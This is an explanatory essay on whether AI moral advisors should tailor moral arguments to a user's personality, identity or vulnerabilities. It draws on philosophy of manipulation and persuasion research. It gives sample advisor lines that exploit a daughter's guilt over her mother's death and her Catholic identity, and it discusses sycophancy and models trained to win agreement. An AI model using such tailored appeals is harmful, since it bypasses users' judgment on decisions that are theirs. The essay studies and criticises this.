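# Should AI Moral Advisors Tailor Their Arguments to the Person? Psychological Tailoring, Its Dangers and the Cost of Banning It

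## What it means to tailor a moral argument to a person

An AI moral advisor is an AI system that people consult about what is right to do. Some are designed only for this, but people also take moral questions to general chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Tailoring a moral argument means choosing or wording it based on information about the particular listener. An argument written without any such information is a generic argument. The dispute is mainly over psychological tailoring, which fits an argument to a person's personality, identity or vulnerabilities, and over whether to ban moral advisors from using it.

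The idea of an AI moral advisor is older than today's chatbots. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) described software that takes a user's own moral criteria, gathers the facts and picks the option that best meets them. For someone who cares about animals, it might pick a restaurant that serves humanely raised meat. Its verdicts are conditional, in that they tell the user what she ought to do if those are her principles. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since taken on this role. Some scholars would rather these models prompt reflection than give verdicts. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, however, describes long conversations in which users kept asking whether they were doing the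 right thing, and the AI told them what they "should" and "must" do about dating, spending and careers.

How common this is depends on what one counts. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on a million Claude conversations that Anthropic sampled from March and April 2026. About 639,000 remained after filtering for unique users, and roughly 6% of those sought guidance on what the user personally should do. Ethics was one of nine topics, though moral questions surely turn up under relationships and parenting too. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) found a much lower share. A classifier marked 92 of 10,000 requests as seeking advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between values. The count covered only opening messages, so it misses dilemmas that emerge later. In a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future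 Center (2026), 27% of American adult internet users had social or emotional dealings with AI. Of those, 53% agreed that they turn to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 31% had used it to explore major family issues.

### A ladder of tailoring

Researchers use "personalization" for very different things. *Clarifying the Concepts of Personalization and Tailoring of eHealth Technologies* gives two examples from health advice. One is a leaflet labeled as relevant to mothers, and the other is a program that shows the arguments for eating fruit only to people who say they eat none. The label doesn't change the leaflet's argument, while the program selects an argument that is useful to the reader.

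One useful way to sort tailored moral arguments is by what they are tailored to, from the facts of the case to the listener's weak points. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she may move her father into a care home against his wish. The answer is yes in every version, and only the argument changes. The generic version might be: "A parent's wish about where to live deserves great weight, but it can be overridden when home has become dangerous and no smaller step would make it safe."

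| Rung | What the advisor has to go on | What it would say |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the case | Her father has dementia and has fallen three times at night; she can find no night carer | "He no longer understands the danger, and nobody can sit with him at night. His refusal weighs less than it would from a man who knew the risk." |
| Level of knowledge | She does not know how doctors judge whether a patient can decide for himself | "Doctors check whether he can understand this decision and weigh its consequences. They call that capacity, and you can ask for an assessment first." |
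| Stated beliefs and objections | She objects that she promised him never to do this | "You promised when he could still manage the stairs and the stove. Looking after him may now ask something different of you." |
| Stated values | She says that family loyalty matters most to her | "You put loyalty first. Choosing a home near you and turning up every evening is a way of being loyal to him." |
| Group identity | She has mentioned her Catholic parish in passing | "Many Catholic families have made this choice. Catholics like you know that honouring a father means keeping him safe." |
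| Personality | Her messages suggest someone orderly and dutiful | "You plan ahead and don't leave things to chance. A responsible daughter settles this before the next fall." |
| Vulnerabilities | She once wrote that her mother died alone and that she blames herself | "You weren't there when your mother died. If he falls tonight with nobody in the house, you will carry that twice." |

Content tailoring uses the bottom three rungs: the person's situation, her knowledge, and her stated beliefs and objections. Psychological tailoring uses the top three. They differ in whether the information bears on the moral question. If her father had never fallen, or if she had never made the promise, the right answer might change, or at least the considerations she has to weigh. Her orderliness and her guilt about her mother have no bearing on whether her father's refusal binds her, but they affect which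 sentence she will find hard to resist. The last argument in the table would influence her just as strongly if her father were perfectly safe.

The line is less clear than it looks in the table. If the woman asks what her church teaches about duties to parents, her religion is part of the question, and an answer that draws on it is content tailoring. Her exhaustion affects whether care at home can go on, but it is also a passing state that makes her easier to influence against her interests, which is what "vulnerability" means here. An advisor could even use what it has on record about her mother to protect her judgment, by saying, "Some of the pressure you feel may come from your mother's death. It might help to look at your father's case without it." The ladder sorts arguments by the information they use, so a high rung alone does not make an argument manipulative, in the sense of bypassing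 a person's judgment instead of informing it.

### Why stated values are the disputed middle

Giubilini and Savulescu think an AI moral advisor would have no basis for its advice without the user's values. The advisor they propose would ask the user questions, record her answers and derive a set of rules for later advice. If an advisor works this way, the user's values are premises she has supplied herself, as her beliefs and objections are.

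But psychologists also measure values, and persuaders use the measurements. The best-known scheme, moral foundations theory, sorts moral concerns into five kinds. Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) describe them in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* as care (protecting others from suffering), fairness (justice and equitable treatment), loyalty (allegiance to one's group), authority (respect for hierarchy and rules) and purity (sanctity and the avoidance of contamination). A newer questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality (reward according to merit). In American politics, liberals tend to put care and fairness first, while conservatives spread their concern more evenly over all five. Someone who wants a conservative to accept a policy can therefore appeal to loyalty or purity, whatever their own reasons for supporting it. Arguing for a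 position in terms of values the listener already holds is called moral reframing.

Either description fits the loyalty argument in the table. If the advisor started from the woman's loyalty and asked what it requires, it has helped her apply her own principle. If it had already settled on the care home and appealed to loyalty because she responds to that word, the argument works as a sales technique. The wording can be identical in both cases, so she cannot tell from it which process produced the argument. The research literature does not settle how to classify values either. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) relays an argument by the psychologists Teeny and Matz that demographic facts are weak material for persuasion, and that persuaders should instead use richer psychological characteristics, which include moral foundations as well as personality traits.

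Values are also an unreliable premise for a moral argument. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, a paper on personalized moral assistants, criticizes earlier proposals on the grounds that people's values often change and that people often do not recognize or explicitly hold them. An advisor that relies on values will therefore have to guess some of them, and a guessed value looks much more like a psychological profile than a stated one does. Even questionnaires can measure values poorly. Musa and colleagues report that the loyalty questions on the original moral foundations questionnaire scored as low as 0.24 on a standard index of how consistently people answer related questions, where the maximum is 1.

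The usual scheme for personality is the Big Five, which scores people on openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (self-control, reliability), extraversion (sociability, energy), agreeableness (compassion, politeness) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel stress). Each trait is a sliding scale, and in a typical questionnaire people rate sixty short statements about themselves. A highly agreeable daughter might hear less about planning than the daughter in the table, and more about how relieved her brothers would be.

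### How an advisor comes to know its user

The simplest way for a model to learn about a user is to be told. The user may describe herself, or a company or researcher may put a description in the model's instructions. In the experiment *Tailored Truths* (2025), the instructions listed the user's gender, age, country, profession, education and Big Five scores, and told the model to persuade accordingly. This resembles microtargeting, which means sending different persuasive messages to different people based on data about them. But experiments give models very different information. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) supplied six demographic and political facts. The simplest of the three methods in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) supplied the user's initial opinion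 and her own explanation of it, which is content tailoring. All of this is called personalization, so a result about "personalization" may concern any level of tailoring.

A memory profile is a stored summary of what an assistant has learned about a user, which the software feeds into later conversations. Yazan and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude both store such memories and let users enter their occupation, interests or values directly. With memory, an assistant can use a detail long after the user shared it. The woman may have mentioned her mother's death in March, while asking for help with a letter, and may not have that conversation in mind when she asks about her father in October.

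The remaining way is to infer things about the person from the conversation. Word choice, apologies and the order in which worries come up all reveal something about the person, and Salvi and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from social media posts and messages. Sometimes this is clearly useful. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. The model answered that the texts were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

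A model can also adapt its advice to the listener without being given a profile. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the charity the full £97 in all 20 tries. When it suggested a sum in live chats with participants, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisors suggested. Maier and colleagues conclude that the model had accommodated the user's perspective. That is closer to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror its user, than to a chosen tactic, but it means that switching off memory would not produce generic advice.

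### How researchers measure the effect

Studies of persuasion report their results in several units, which are easy to confuse. The simplest is the percentage-point effect. Hackenburg and colleagues had people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and compared those whom a chatbot had tried to persuade with a control group that had no such conversation. If the persuaded group averages 58 and the control group 50, the effect is 8 points. A chatbot told to be as persuasive as it could moved people by 8.34 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. The second effect is 27% larger than the first, but the difference is only a little more than 2 points on the 100-point scale.

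Odds ratios need more care. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six but odds of one to five, or 0.2. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. In the donation experiment, 87% of the AI advisors affirmed what the person was doing, against 47% of the human ones. The odds ratio was 7.37, yet the AI advisors affirmed people less than twice as often. The best-known result in this field is also stated in odds. Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4, given personal data about its debating opponent, had 81.2% higher odds of winning greater agreement than a human debater without such data. Where the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was ahead 64.4% of the time. This comparison is between a machine and people, so it does not isolate the effect of tailoring. *Author Correction*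 (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected increase in odds of 48.7% for GPT-4 with the data over GPT-4 without it, with a margin of error that includes no difference.

Cohen's *d* lets readers compare studies that used different scales. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. An 8-point effect on a scale where the standard deviation is 25 gives a *d* of 0.32. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though the primer *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* calls these values arbitrary and points out that a *d* of 0.1 would matter a great deal if it meant fewer suicides. A large *d* on a rating can also occur with no detectable change in behavior. Participants in the donation experiment rated the AI advisors as more rational than the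 human ones, with a *d* of 0.98, but donated no differently. Values also depend on the study's design. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports immediate shifts of 0.735 to 1.576, but it measured the same 53 people repeatedly, and effect sizes from repeated measurements are not always calculated with the same standard deviation as those from separate groups.

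### Four answers

Some would bar moral advisors from psychological tailoring because it influences the person without adding to the reasons for the conclusion. Others would welcome it, since advice that ignores who is asking can be useless or cruel. Sceptics think tailoring matters less than a chatbot's general persuasiveness or its readiness to agree with its user. A fourth option is to forbid only some kinds of tailoring, such as arguments that exploit grief, guilt or loneliness, and allow the rest.

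## The case for barring moral advisors from psychological tailoring

Most of the philosophers whose work supports a ban were writing about advertising and election campaigns. Advertisers and campaigns approach people uninvited, seeking a purchase or a vote. A person who consults a moral advisor has asked for help, and the advisor may have no stake in what she decides, so we can't assume the same arguments apply. The best-known argument is that psychological tailoring is manipulation. Others concern how much a listener's agreement counts as evidence, how people discover moral mistakes, and what happens to public debate when everyone hears a different argument.

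### Hidden influence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with a list of tactics that includes charming people, making them feel guilty and exaggerating. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Online Manipulation* that these tactics have concealment in common. Someone who persuades offers reasons or incentives openly, and even the victim of coercion knows that every acceptable option but one has been removed. A manipulator influences a person's beliefs, desires or emotions without her awareness, or in a way that defeats assumptions she can normally rely on.

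On this account, manipulative practices have three marks: they are hidden, they exploit a weakness in how someone makes decisions, and they target the individual. Only the first is strictly necessary. Targeting makes manipulation worse because it lets the manipulator pick that person's particular weakness. Jongepier and Klenk, in a survey also called *Online Manipulation*, likewise call personalization an "aggravating factor". Susser and colleagues' clearest example is a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which reportedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as fourteen when they felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied targeting advertisements this way.

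A manipulator does not have to lie. Susser and colleagues describe someone who, during a disagreement, subtly mentions an unrelated matter that their partner still feels guilty about, to wear down the partner's resolve. The advisor in the care-home example does much the same by bringing up the death of the woman's mother. She can see that it mentioned her mother, but not that it picked the subject out of a months-old conversation because guilt would move her.

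The tailoring is hidden enough to count as manipulation because the daughter assumes that a moral advisor raises whatever bears on her question, when this one raises whatever will move her. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, since people can roughly guess why the warnings are there. The warnings would become manipulative if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce them, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers. The advisor's tailoring would be manipulative even if the care home were the right choice. On this account, friends who secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol have manipulated you, even if you agree that you shouldn't drink.

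This argument supports a duty to disclose tailoring more directly than it supports a ban. If tailoring is wrong because it is hidden, disclosing it removes the wrong. Susser and colleagues accept this, and hold that a person who knows someone is guilt-tripping her is not being manipulated. By their standard, an advisor that announced "I'm mentioning your mother because guilt tends to move you" would not be manipulative.

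### Influence that is careless about reasons

Klenk thinks the hiddenness test is mistaken in *(Online) Manipulation*. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her how sick with fear her parents will be. His tactic is manipulative even if it is entirely obvious. Klenk also objects that the test makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices, so the natural remedy would be to train victims to notice it and leave the manipulators alone.

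By his own test, a person acts manipulatively if she tries to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to him any reasons to do so. One way to apply the test is to ask whether she would have used the same method if it had revealed no reasons. A conscientious advisor mentions the father's three falls because they show why his refusal weighs less than it otherwise would, and would leave them out if they didn't show this. An advisor that mentions the mother's death because it works would mention it even if it revealed no reasons.

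Klenk's test also distinguishes the two versions of the loyalty argument. An advisor that had already settled on the care home would have appealed to thrift instead if that had been more likely to persuade the woman, while an advisor working out what her loyalty requires would not have.

But Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He suspects that parents often manipulate young children permissibly, and he accepts that much ordinary selling counts as manipulation under his test. A ban therefore also needs the premise that carelessness about reasons is wrong in a moral advisor. That premise is plausible because a moral advisor offers to help people see what they have reason to do, which few people expect of a car salesman.

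A harder problem is that both accounts refer to what the manipulator intends, and software may intend nothing. Nys and Engelen (2022), in *Commercial Online Choice Architecture*, hold that manipulation always needs an intention but locate it in the company, with the software as its tool. This works when a company sets out to exploit people, but less well when a model learned to do so in training and nobody wanted it to. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, objects that in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can identify a manipulative intention or attitude. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* suggests looking at function instead, since a website's design can serve to influence visitors in a certain way even if no individual meant it to. For a chatbot, the question would be why training favored replies of this kind, perhaps because they helped users see reasons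 or perhaps only because they won users' approval.

Luciano Floridi worries about the power of AI persuasion that is relentless, cheap, always available and fitted to the individual, which he calls "hypersuasion". This describes a danger but doesn't provide a test for manipulation. An advisor that reminded the woman every evening of her father's falls might be just as hard to resist while giving her only good reasons. On Floridi's view, the case for a ban also depends on how strong the influence turns out to be, and Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, considers the specific manipulation risks of generative AI inadequately investigated.

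### Treating people as a mere means

In *Microtargeting People as a Mere Means*, Jongepier and Wieland (2022) want an objection to tailoring that holds even if it hardly works. They quote a colleague who said that buying the wrong shoes because of personalized advertisements wasn't the worry: "it's their indifferent attitude towards me that bothers me."

Their test adapts one by the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld. You use someone merely as a means if you do not, as a matter of moral principle, make your use of her conditional on her genuine consent. The test concerns whether you care about her consent, so her click on a cookie notice doesn't show whether you pass. Jongepier and Wieland list eleven ways of failing to care enough, including keeping a person uninformed, making it harder for her to protest, pressuring her, and tricking her into being used. They argue that microtargeting usually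 fails the test by tricking people, because campaigns that tell each voter what that voter wants to hear are interested only in getting votes, not in what voters think.

Jongepier and Wieland hold that acting partly for your own ends is enough to count as using someone, and a company that sells subscriptions to a moral advisor has ends of its own. They go further, arguing that someone who borrows your money on a false promise, invests it and gives everything to a charity you love has still used you merely as a means. By the same reasoning, an advisor that plays on the daughter's guilt for her own good has not shown that it cares whether she agrees to the treatment.

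This account of manipulation comes closer than the others to supporting a ban. Jongepier and Wieland say that a ban on political microtargeting would not be exaggerated, since campaigns are unlikely to adopt a caring version of it. But they accept that a caring version is possible, and that addressing people in terms of their own values and concerns can be a way of respecting them. A user might say, "I keep putting this off. Use whatever will get through to me, and stop when I tell you." An advisor that appeals to her dutiful personality only because she asked seems to pass this account's test, but a complete ban would still stop it.

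In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on deception and manipulation than people ordinarily apply to one another. Such standards could justify barring AI moral advisors from tailoring their arguments to the listener, even though nobody proposes to bar human advisors from doing so. One reason to hold AI moral advisors to stricter standards is scale. A popular chatbot that exploits guilt affects everyone who brings it a similar problem, which is many more people than a priest could affect in his parish.

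### Can true and relevant reasons manipulate?

Gorin (2014) argues in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* that manipulation need not bypass or subvert a person's capacity to reason. This challenges the assumption behind the objection that an advisor cannot be manipulating anyone if it gives true and relevant reasons, however it selected them.

In one of Gorin's cases, James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and thinks that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques considers them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James has not clouded his cousin's reasoning. One could reply that he exploited a mistake, since Jacques was wrong to think that atheism would justify suicide, so Gorin adds a case without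 a mistake. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months, and prepares by giving you sensible advice and sound arguments until you trust him. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Everything he told you was true and useful, but Gorin thinks he was manipulating you throughout.

Suppose a chain of care homes runs the advisor in the care-home example. The advisor tells the woman about the falls, the dementia and the difficulty of finding a night carer, all accurately, but it does so to fill a room. Most people would feel manipulated if they found this out, because the chain hid its purpose. Gorin's cases all depend on something similar. They show that people can manipulate others with true reasons, but not that an advisor with no hidden purpose manipulates a user by choosing, among several true and relevant reasons, the one she will find easiest to take in. Gorin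 also denies that manipulation is always wrong. His example is a doctor who words the options so that a severely depressed patient can make the choice that fits her own considered judgment.

Giving reasons can also be disrespectful without being manipulative. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that it can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of the other person's agency, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is hers to make. If the woman asked only how to hire a night carer, and the advisor argued for a care home because it doubted she could face the question by herself, all three conditions might hold. If she asked what she ought to do, the advisor would be much less clearly intruding. A published comment on Tsai, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, accepts that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but holds that it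 is wrong because it goes against the person's will. This account supports a ban somewhat better, because a woman who invites reasons has not necessarily invited the advisor to use her guilt to persuade her.

However, Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats offering people reasons on moral matters as an essential way of recognizing that they are rational agents. An advisor that held back a good reason because it suited her personality would deny her that recognition. The reply to the objection therefore only partly succeeds. An advisor can manipulate someone even with a true reason, but it would be far better to ban an argument about guilt that has no bearing on the father's refusal than a relevant reason in well-chosen words.

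### What being convinced is worth

Tailoring can be a problem even when the advisor means well and isn't trying to manipulate anyone. When people find a moral argument convincing, they usually take that as some sign that its conclusion is right. The sign is weaker the more often the argument would have convinced them even if its conclusion were wrong.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a generic argument convinces 60% of listeners when its conclusion is right and 30% when its conclusion is wrong. Conviction is then twice as likely if the conclusion is right, a likelihood ratio of 2, so a convinced listener who started at even odds should move to two to one, or from 50% to 67%. Now suppose a tailored argument convinces 85% when its conclusion is right and 70% when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.2, and the same listener should move only to 55%.

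The table applies these invented rates to 200 listeners, half of whom hear an argument for a right conclusion and half for a wrong one.

| Argument | Convinced of a right conclusion | Convinced of a wrong conclusion | Share of the convinced who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 60 of 90 (67%) |
| Tailored | 85 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 85 of 155 (55%) |

Tailoring brings 25 more people to a right conclusion and 40 more to a wrong one. A listener who doesn't know the argument was tailored to her will also trust her conviction too much, because she will treat it as if a generic argument had produced it.

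Tailoring can help wrong conclusions this much simply by selecting which arguments a listener hears. Suppose an advisor has five arguments for the same conclusion, each with the generic success rates above, and can tell in advance which of them would work on a given listener. If the five succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one would convince her is 99% when the conclusion is right and 83% when it is wrong. Her agreement now justifies raising confidence in the conclusion from 50% to only 54%, even though each argument is as good as before. Real arguments overlap and real advisors can't predict so well, so the actual effect would be smaller. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in Gorin's paper, says a manipulator judges arguments "not by their quality but by their efficacy."

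The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't count against every kind of tailoring. Suppose an advisor clears up a misunderstanding that was keeping people from seeing a good point, and now convinces 90% of them when it is right and still only 30% when it is wrong. The likelihood ratio rises to 3, and being convinced justifies moving to 75% confidence. Tailoring does damage when it works about equally well whether the conclusion is right or wrong. Appeals to the woman's guilt or group identity work this way, but an answer to her stated objection may not. Some defenders of tailoring argue that fitting advice to a person improves her understanding.

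A generic argument that a developer had polished until it convinced 85% and 70% of listeners would be equally weak evidence. The objection is therefore to choosing arguments by how well they persuade, and psychological tailoring is a particularly fine-grained way of doing that.

A defender could also say that a good advisor will mostly argue for right conclusions, so tailoring will do little harm. If the advisor picks the right side 90% of the time, a listener who knows this should be 90% confident before she hears any argument. If the generic argument then convinces her, she should be 95% confident, and if the tailored one does, 92%. She does well either way, but with the tailored argument nearly all of her confidence comes from the advisor's record rather than her own assessment of the reasons. Relying on the record would be fine for many factual questions, but with a moral question, someone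 first has to establish that the advisor has such a record.

### No agreed outside check

When people accept a moral argument for the wrong reasons, there is no agreed measurement to correct them. If an advisor persuades the woman that an alarm on her father's bed will prevent falls, she will find out within a few months whether it was right. But if it persuades her that she doesn't have to respect his refusal to move into a home, nothing that happens afterward will settle the question. Even if he is content there, he may still have had a right to stay in his own house.

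Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, worries that even "aligned" AI systems, meaning roughly those that try to do what people want, could unintentionally corrupt human values. Machine learning systems tend to fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a system err. They also fail under distributional shift, when they meet situations unlike those they learned from. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses.

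An advisor that tailors its arguments by trying one appeal after another until the user agrees is doing something close to searching for adversarial examples, inputs that make a system err, except that the system is her moral judgment. Developers can easily measure whether she agreed but not whether she was right to, so training on agreement will make the advisor more persuasive whether or not it helps users judge well.

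However, "corruption" is hard to apply here. If no outside standard exists, what one person calls corruption another may call moral progress, and people have often improved their values because a story or an appeal to sympathy moved them. Supporters of a ban can answer that they are judging the process, and that a change of mind is suspect if the person would disown it on learning how it came about. This test is usable, but it brings the argument back toward the accounts of manipulation.

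People discover moral mistakes too, through regret, conflict with their other convictions, and criticism. But regret and conflict depend on the same judgment that the advisor has been influencing. If the daughter has come to accept that loyalty means keeping her father safe, she will look back on the move with that idea in mind. A tailored appeal can even soothe the gut feeling that something is wrong, which can stop a person from acting on a clever argument. A bad generic argument would be no easier to check against an outside standard, so the lack of such a standard is not by itself an objection to tailoring in particular. But it does make criticism from other people more important, and tailoring directly affects that criticism.

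### Arguments that nobody else hears

Jongepier and Wieland describe a "chameleon effect" in political advertising, using an example from the legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues. A politician's data suggest that Alice dislikes immigrants, so her advertisements promise to reduce immigration. Bob looks progressive, so his advertisements promise to fight discrimination against immigrants in the job market. People without jobs read that welfare payments will rise, while people who care about taxes read that nobody will receive welfare for more than a year. Even if no message is a lie, voters can't tell what the politician's priorities are, and journalists and opponents can't answer messages they never see. Peter Swire, a former White House privacy official, called the practice "a nearly perfect perversion of the political process".

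Something similar could happen within a family if the woman and her two brothers all consulted the same advisor. She hears about loyalty, the elder brother about being a man who takes charge, and the younger about how little he has visited. When they meet, they find that they all favor the care home. Ordinarily, people who reach the same conclusion for different reasons have some reason to trust it. Here the advisor chose each argument because it would lead that sibling to the care home, so their agreement is worth much less than it appears. They may also never discuss the weak point in any of the arguments, since each has heard only one.

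In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna raises the same concern on a larger scale. He fears that persuasive AI may let a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral and political issues. A generic argument that reaches millions of people can do harm, but philosophers, clergy and newspaper columnists can rebut it, whereas nobody will write a rebuttal to a paragraph that one woman read on her phone.

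People have always been able to seek moral advice in private, from a friend or a priest. Chatbots' answers vary from one conversation to the next even without tailoring. People can also share what a chatbot tells them, so the siblings could read one another's conversations.

If they did, only one of the two kinds of tailoring would give them reasons they could all weigh. The father's three falls would count as a reason for all of them, whichever one the advisor had told. The younger brother could bring up his sister's unanswered objection about her promise, and they could argue about it. But the line about taking charge gives the sister no reason to do anything, and the younger brother's missed visits don't bear on whether their father may refuse to go.

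## The case that good moral advice has to fit the person

The younger brother can weigh his sister's promise only because she brought it up. An advisor writing for a general audience would probably have left it out, and she would have gone on thinking that the promise settled the matter. Defenders of tailoring start from cases like this. They think moral advice should help someone see for herself what she has reason to do, and that nobody can give such help without knowing something about what she already thinks.

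Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, want moral advisors to help people see moral reasons for themselves. They give the example of Rahij telling Sonja that it is raining. She has to take his word for it, but if he points to the window, she can see the rain herself and his reliability no longer matters. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, describe what happens when someone follows advice without seeing the reasons for it. Their character Flora eats the chicken her grandmother has lovingly cooked, but only because an AI recommended it. She may have done the right thing without understanding that the meal was a gesture she should appreciate, and she will be no better at the next decision of this kind. An advisor can only help people see reasons they are able to understand, so it has to start from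 what they know and believe.

### Aristotle on audiences, Socrates on admissions

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle names three means of persuasion: the argument itself, the character the speaker shows, and the state of mind he produces in his listeners. What persuades one person may not persuade another, so a speaker has to know his audience. Aristotle describes several types, including the young, who are hopeful, hot-tempered and fond of honor, and the old, who are cautious and suspicious because life has often disappointed them. He says that people like speeches that match their own character, and that speakers can adapt their words accordingly. This is tailoring to personality, although by type rather than by individual. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, reads him as holding that rhetoric can take advantage of people but is also the best way to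 reach those whom scientific argument leaves unmoved.

Aristotle also gives opponents of tailoring one of their best images. Near the start of the *Rhetoric*, he compares stirring a juror to anger, envy or pity with bending a ruler before measuring with it. By that comparison, the line about the mother's death distorts the listener's judgment. Yet Aristotle later explains in detail how to stir anger and pity, and scholars disagree about how the two parts fit together. One possibility is that a feeling can also help someone judge well when it fits the facts, as fear for the father does if he really is likely to fall.

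Plato's Socrates usually works differently. In the *Gorgias* he says he needs only one witness, the man he is arguing with. He asks for a claim, gets agreement to some further points, and shows that they conflict with it. In the *Republic*, for example, Cephalus seems to think justice means telling the truth and returning what you have borrowed. Socrates asks whether you should return weapons to a friend who lent them to you while sane and wants them back after going mad. Cephalus agrees that you shouldn't, so the definition fails.

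The daughter's promise is a similar case. A Socratic advisor could work from her answers without a profile of her. It would ask whether she had meant the promise to hold even if home became dangerous. If she said yes, the advisor would have to find another argument or accept that she had a point.

A well-known limit of the method is that a contradiction doesn't show which belief to give up. Cephalus could have kept his definition and handed over the weapons. And if both parties share a false premise, they can reach a false conclusion without noticing.

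### Reasoning from conjecture

Socrates waits for the other person to grant a premise, but sometimes a speaker has to guess at one, and he may reject it himself. In *Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the political philosopher John Rawls wanted citizens to settle basic political questions by public reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that this requires rules that everyone living under them could in some sense accept. Some people think their religion or philosophy forbids them to endorse such rules. Rawls allows others to argue with them by "conjecture", starting from what they believe to be the person's basic doctrine and trying to show that she can endorse a reasonable political view after all. For example, an atheist might argue from a believer's own scripture that her faith gives her grounds to support religious freedom.

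Rawls adds conditions to keep conjecture from becoming manipulative. The speaker must be sincere and openly explain what he is trying to do. He must say that he does not assert the premises he is using, and that he is trying to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly his own.

In *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, Schwartzman (2012) develops this into a way of arguing with citizens who reject public reason, and defends it against the charges that it is insincere, that it is a kind of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret other people's beliefs. Disclosure does much to answer the charge of insincerity, since the listener knows that the speaker doesn't share her premise. The worry about outsiders' authority is more serious for a popular chatbot than for a neighbor. A chatbot that tells millions of Catholics what their faith permits could gradually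 change what Catholics believe, even if it presents each answer as tentative.

The advisor in the care-home example told the daughter, "Catholics like you know that honouring a father means keeping him safe." That treats a disputed reading of her religion as something she already accepts, and makes disagreement feel disloyal. An advisor that met Rawls's conditions might say, "You mentioned your parish. I'm not speaking as a Catholic, but I think your church's teaching on honouring parents leaves room for a care home. Have I understood it correctly?" Both advisors use the same fact about her identity, but only the second meets Rawls's conditions. The conditions therefore restrict how a speaker uses any kind of information about the listener, and don't match the distinction between content tailoring and psychological tailoring.

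Rawls was writing about political argument between citizens, but his conditions also seem reasonable for a daughter's private decision about her father, since she asked for help and has less reason to be wary. A chatbot may have no doctrine of its own to contrast with hers, but it can still tell her where it got the premise and which conclusion it is arguing for.

### What the proposed advisors would know

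Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, proposed an "agent-tailored moral AI". In a passage that Klincewicz quotes, the system first asks the user to give a weight from 0 to 1 to each value on a list that includes autonomy, not harming others, legality, family relationships and keeping promises. It then scores each option on each value, from −1 (fully compromised) to 1 (fully upheld), and uses the weights to recommend the best option. The table gives invented numbers for the daughter, on the assumption that the system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

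| Value | Her weight | Care home | Staying at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not harming others | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Respecting others' autonomy | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1 |
| Keeping promises | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0 | 0.4 |

With these weights, the advisor would recommend keeping her father at home. If she gave promises no weight, the totals would change to 0.5 and −0.1, and the advisor would recommend the care home.

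Savulescu and Maslen's system would also monitor the user's body and surroundings. If she had slept badly, it might warn her that tired people tend to give too much weight to overall benefit, and that her current view might therefore not reflect her more lasting principles. O'Neill and colleagues describe another part of the system that would prompt her with questions, such as whether she would feel ashamed of going ahead.

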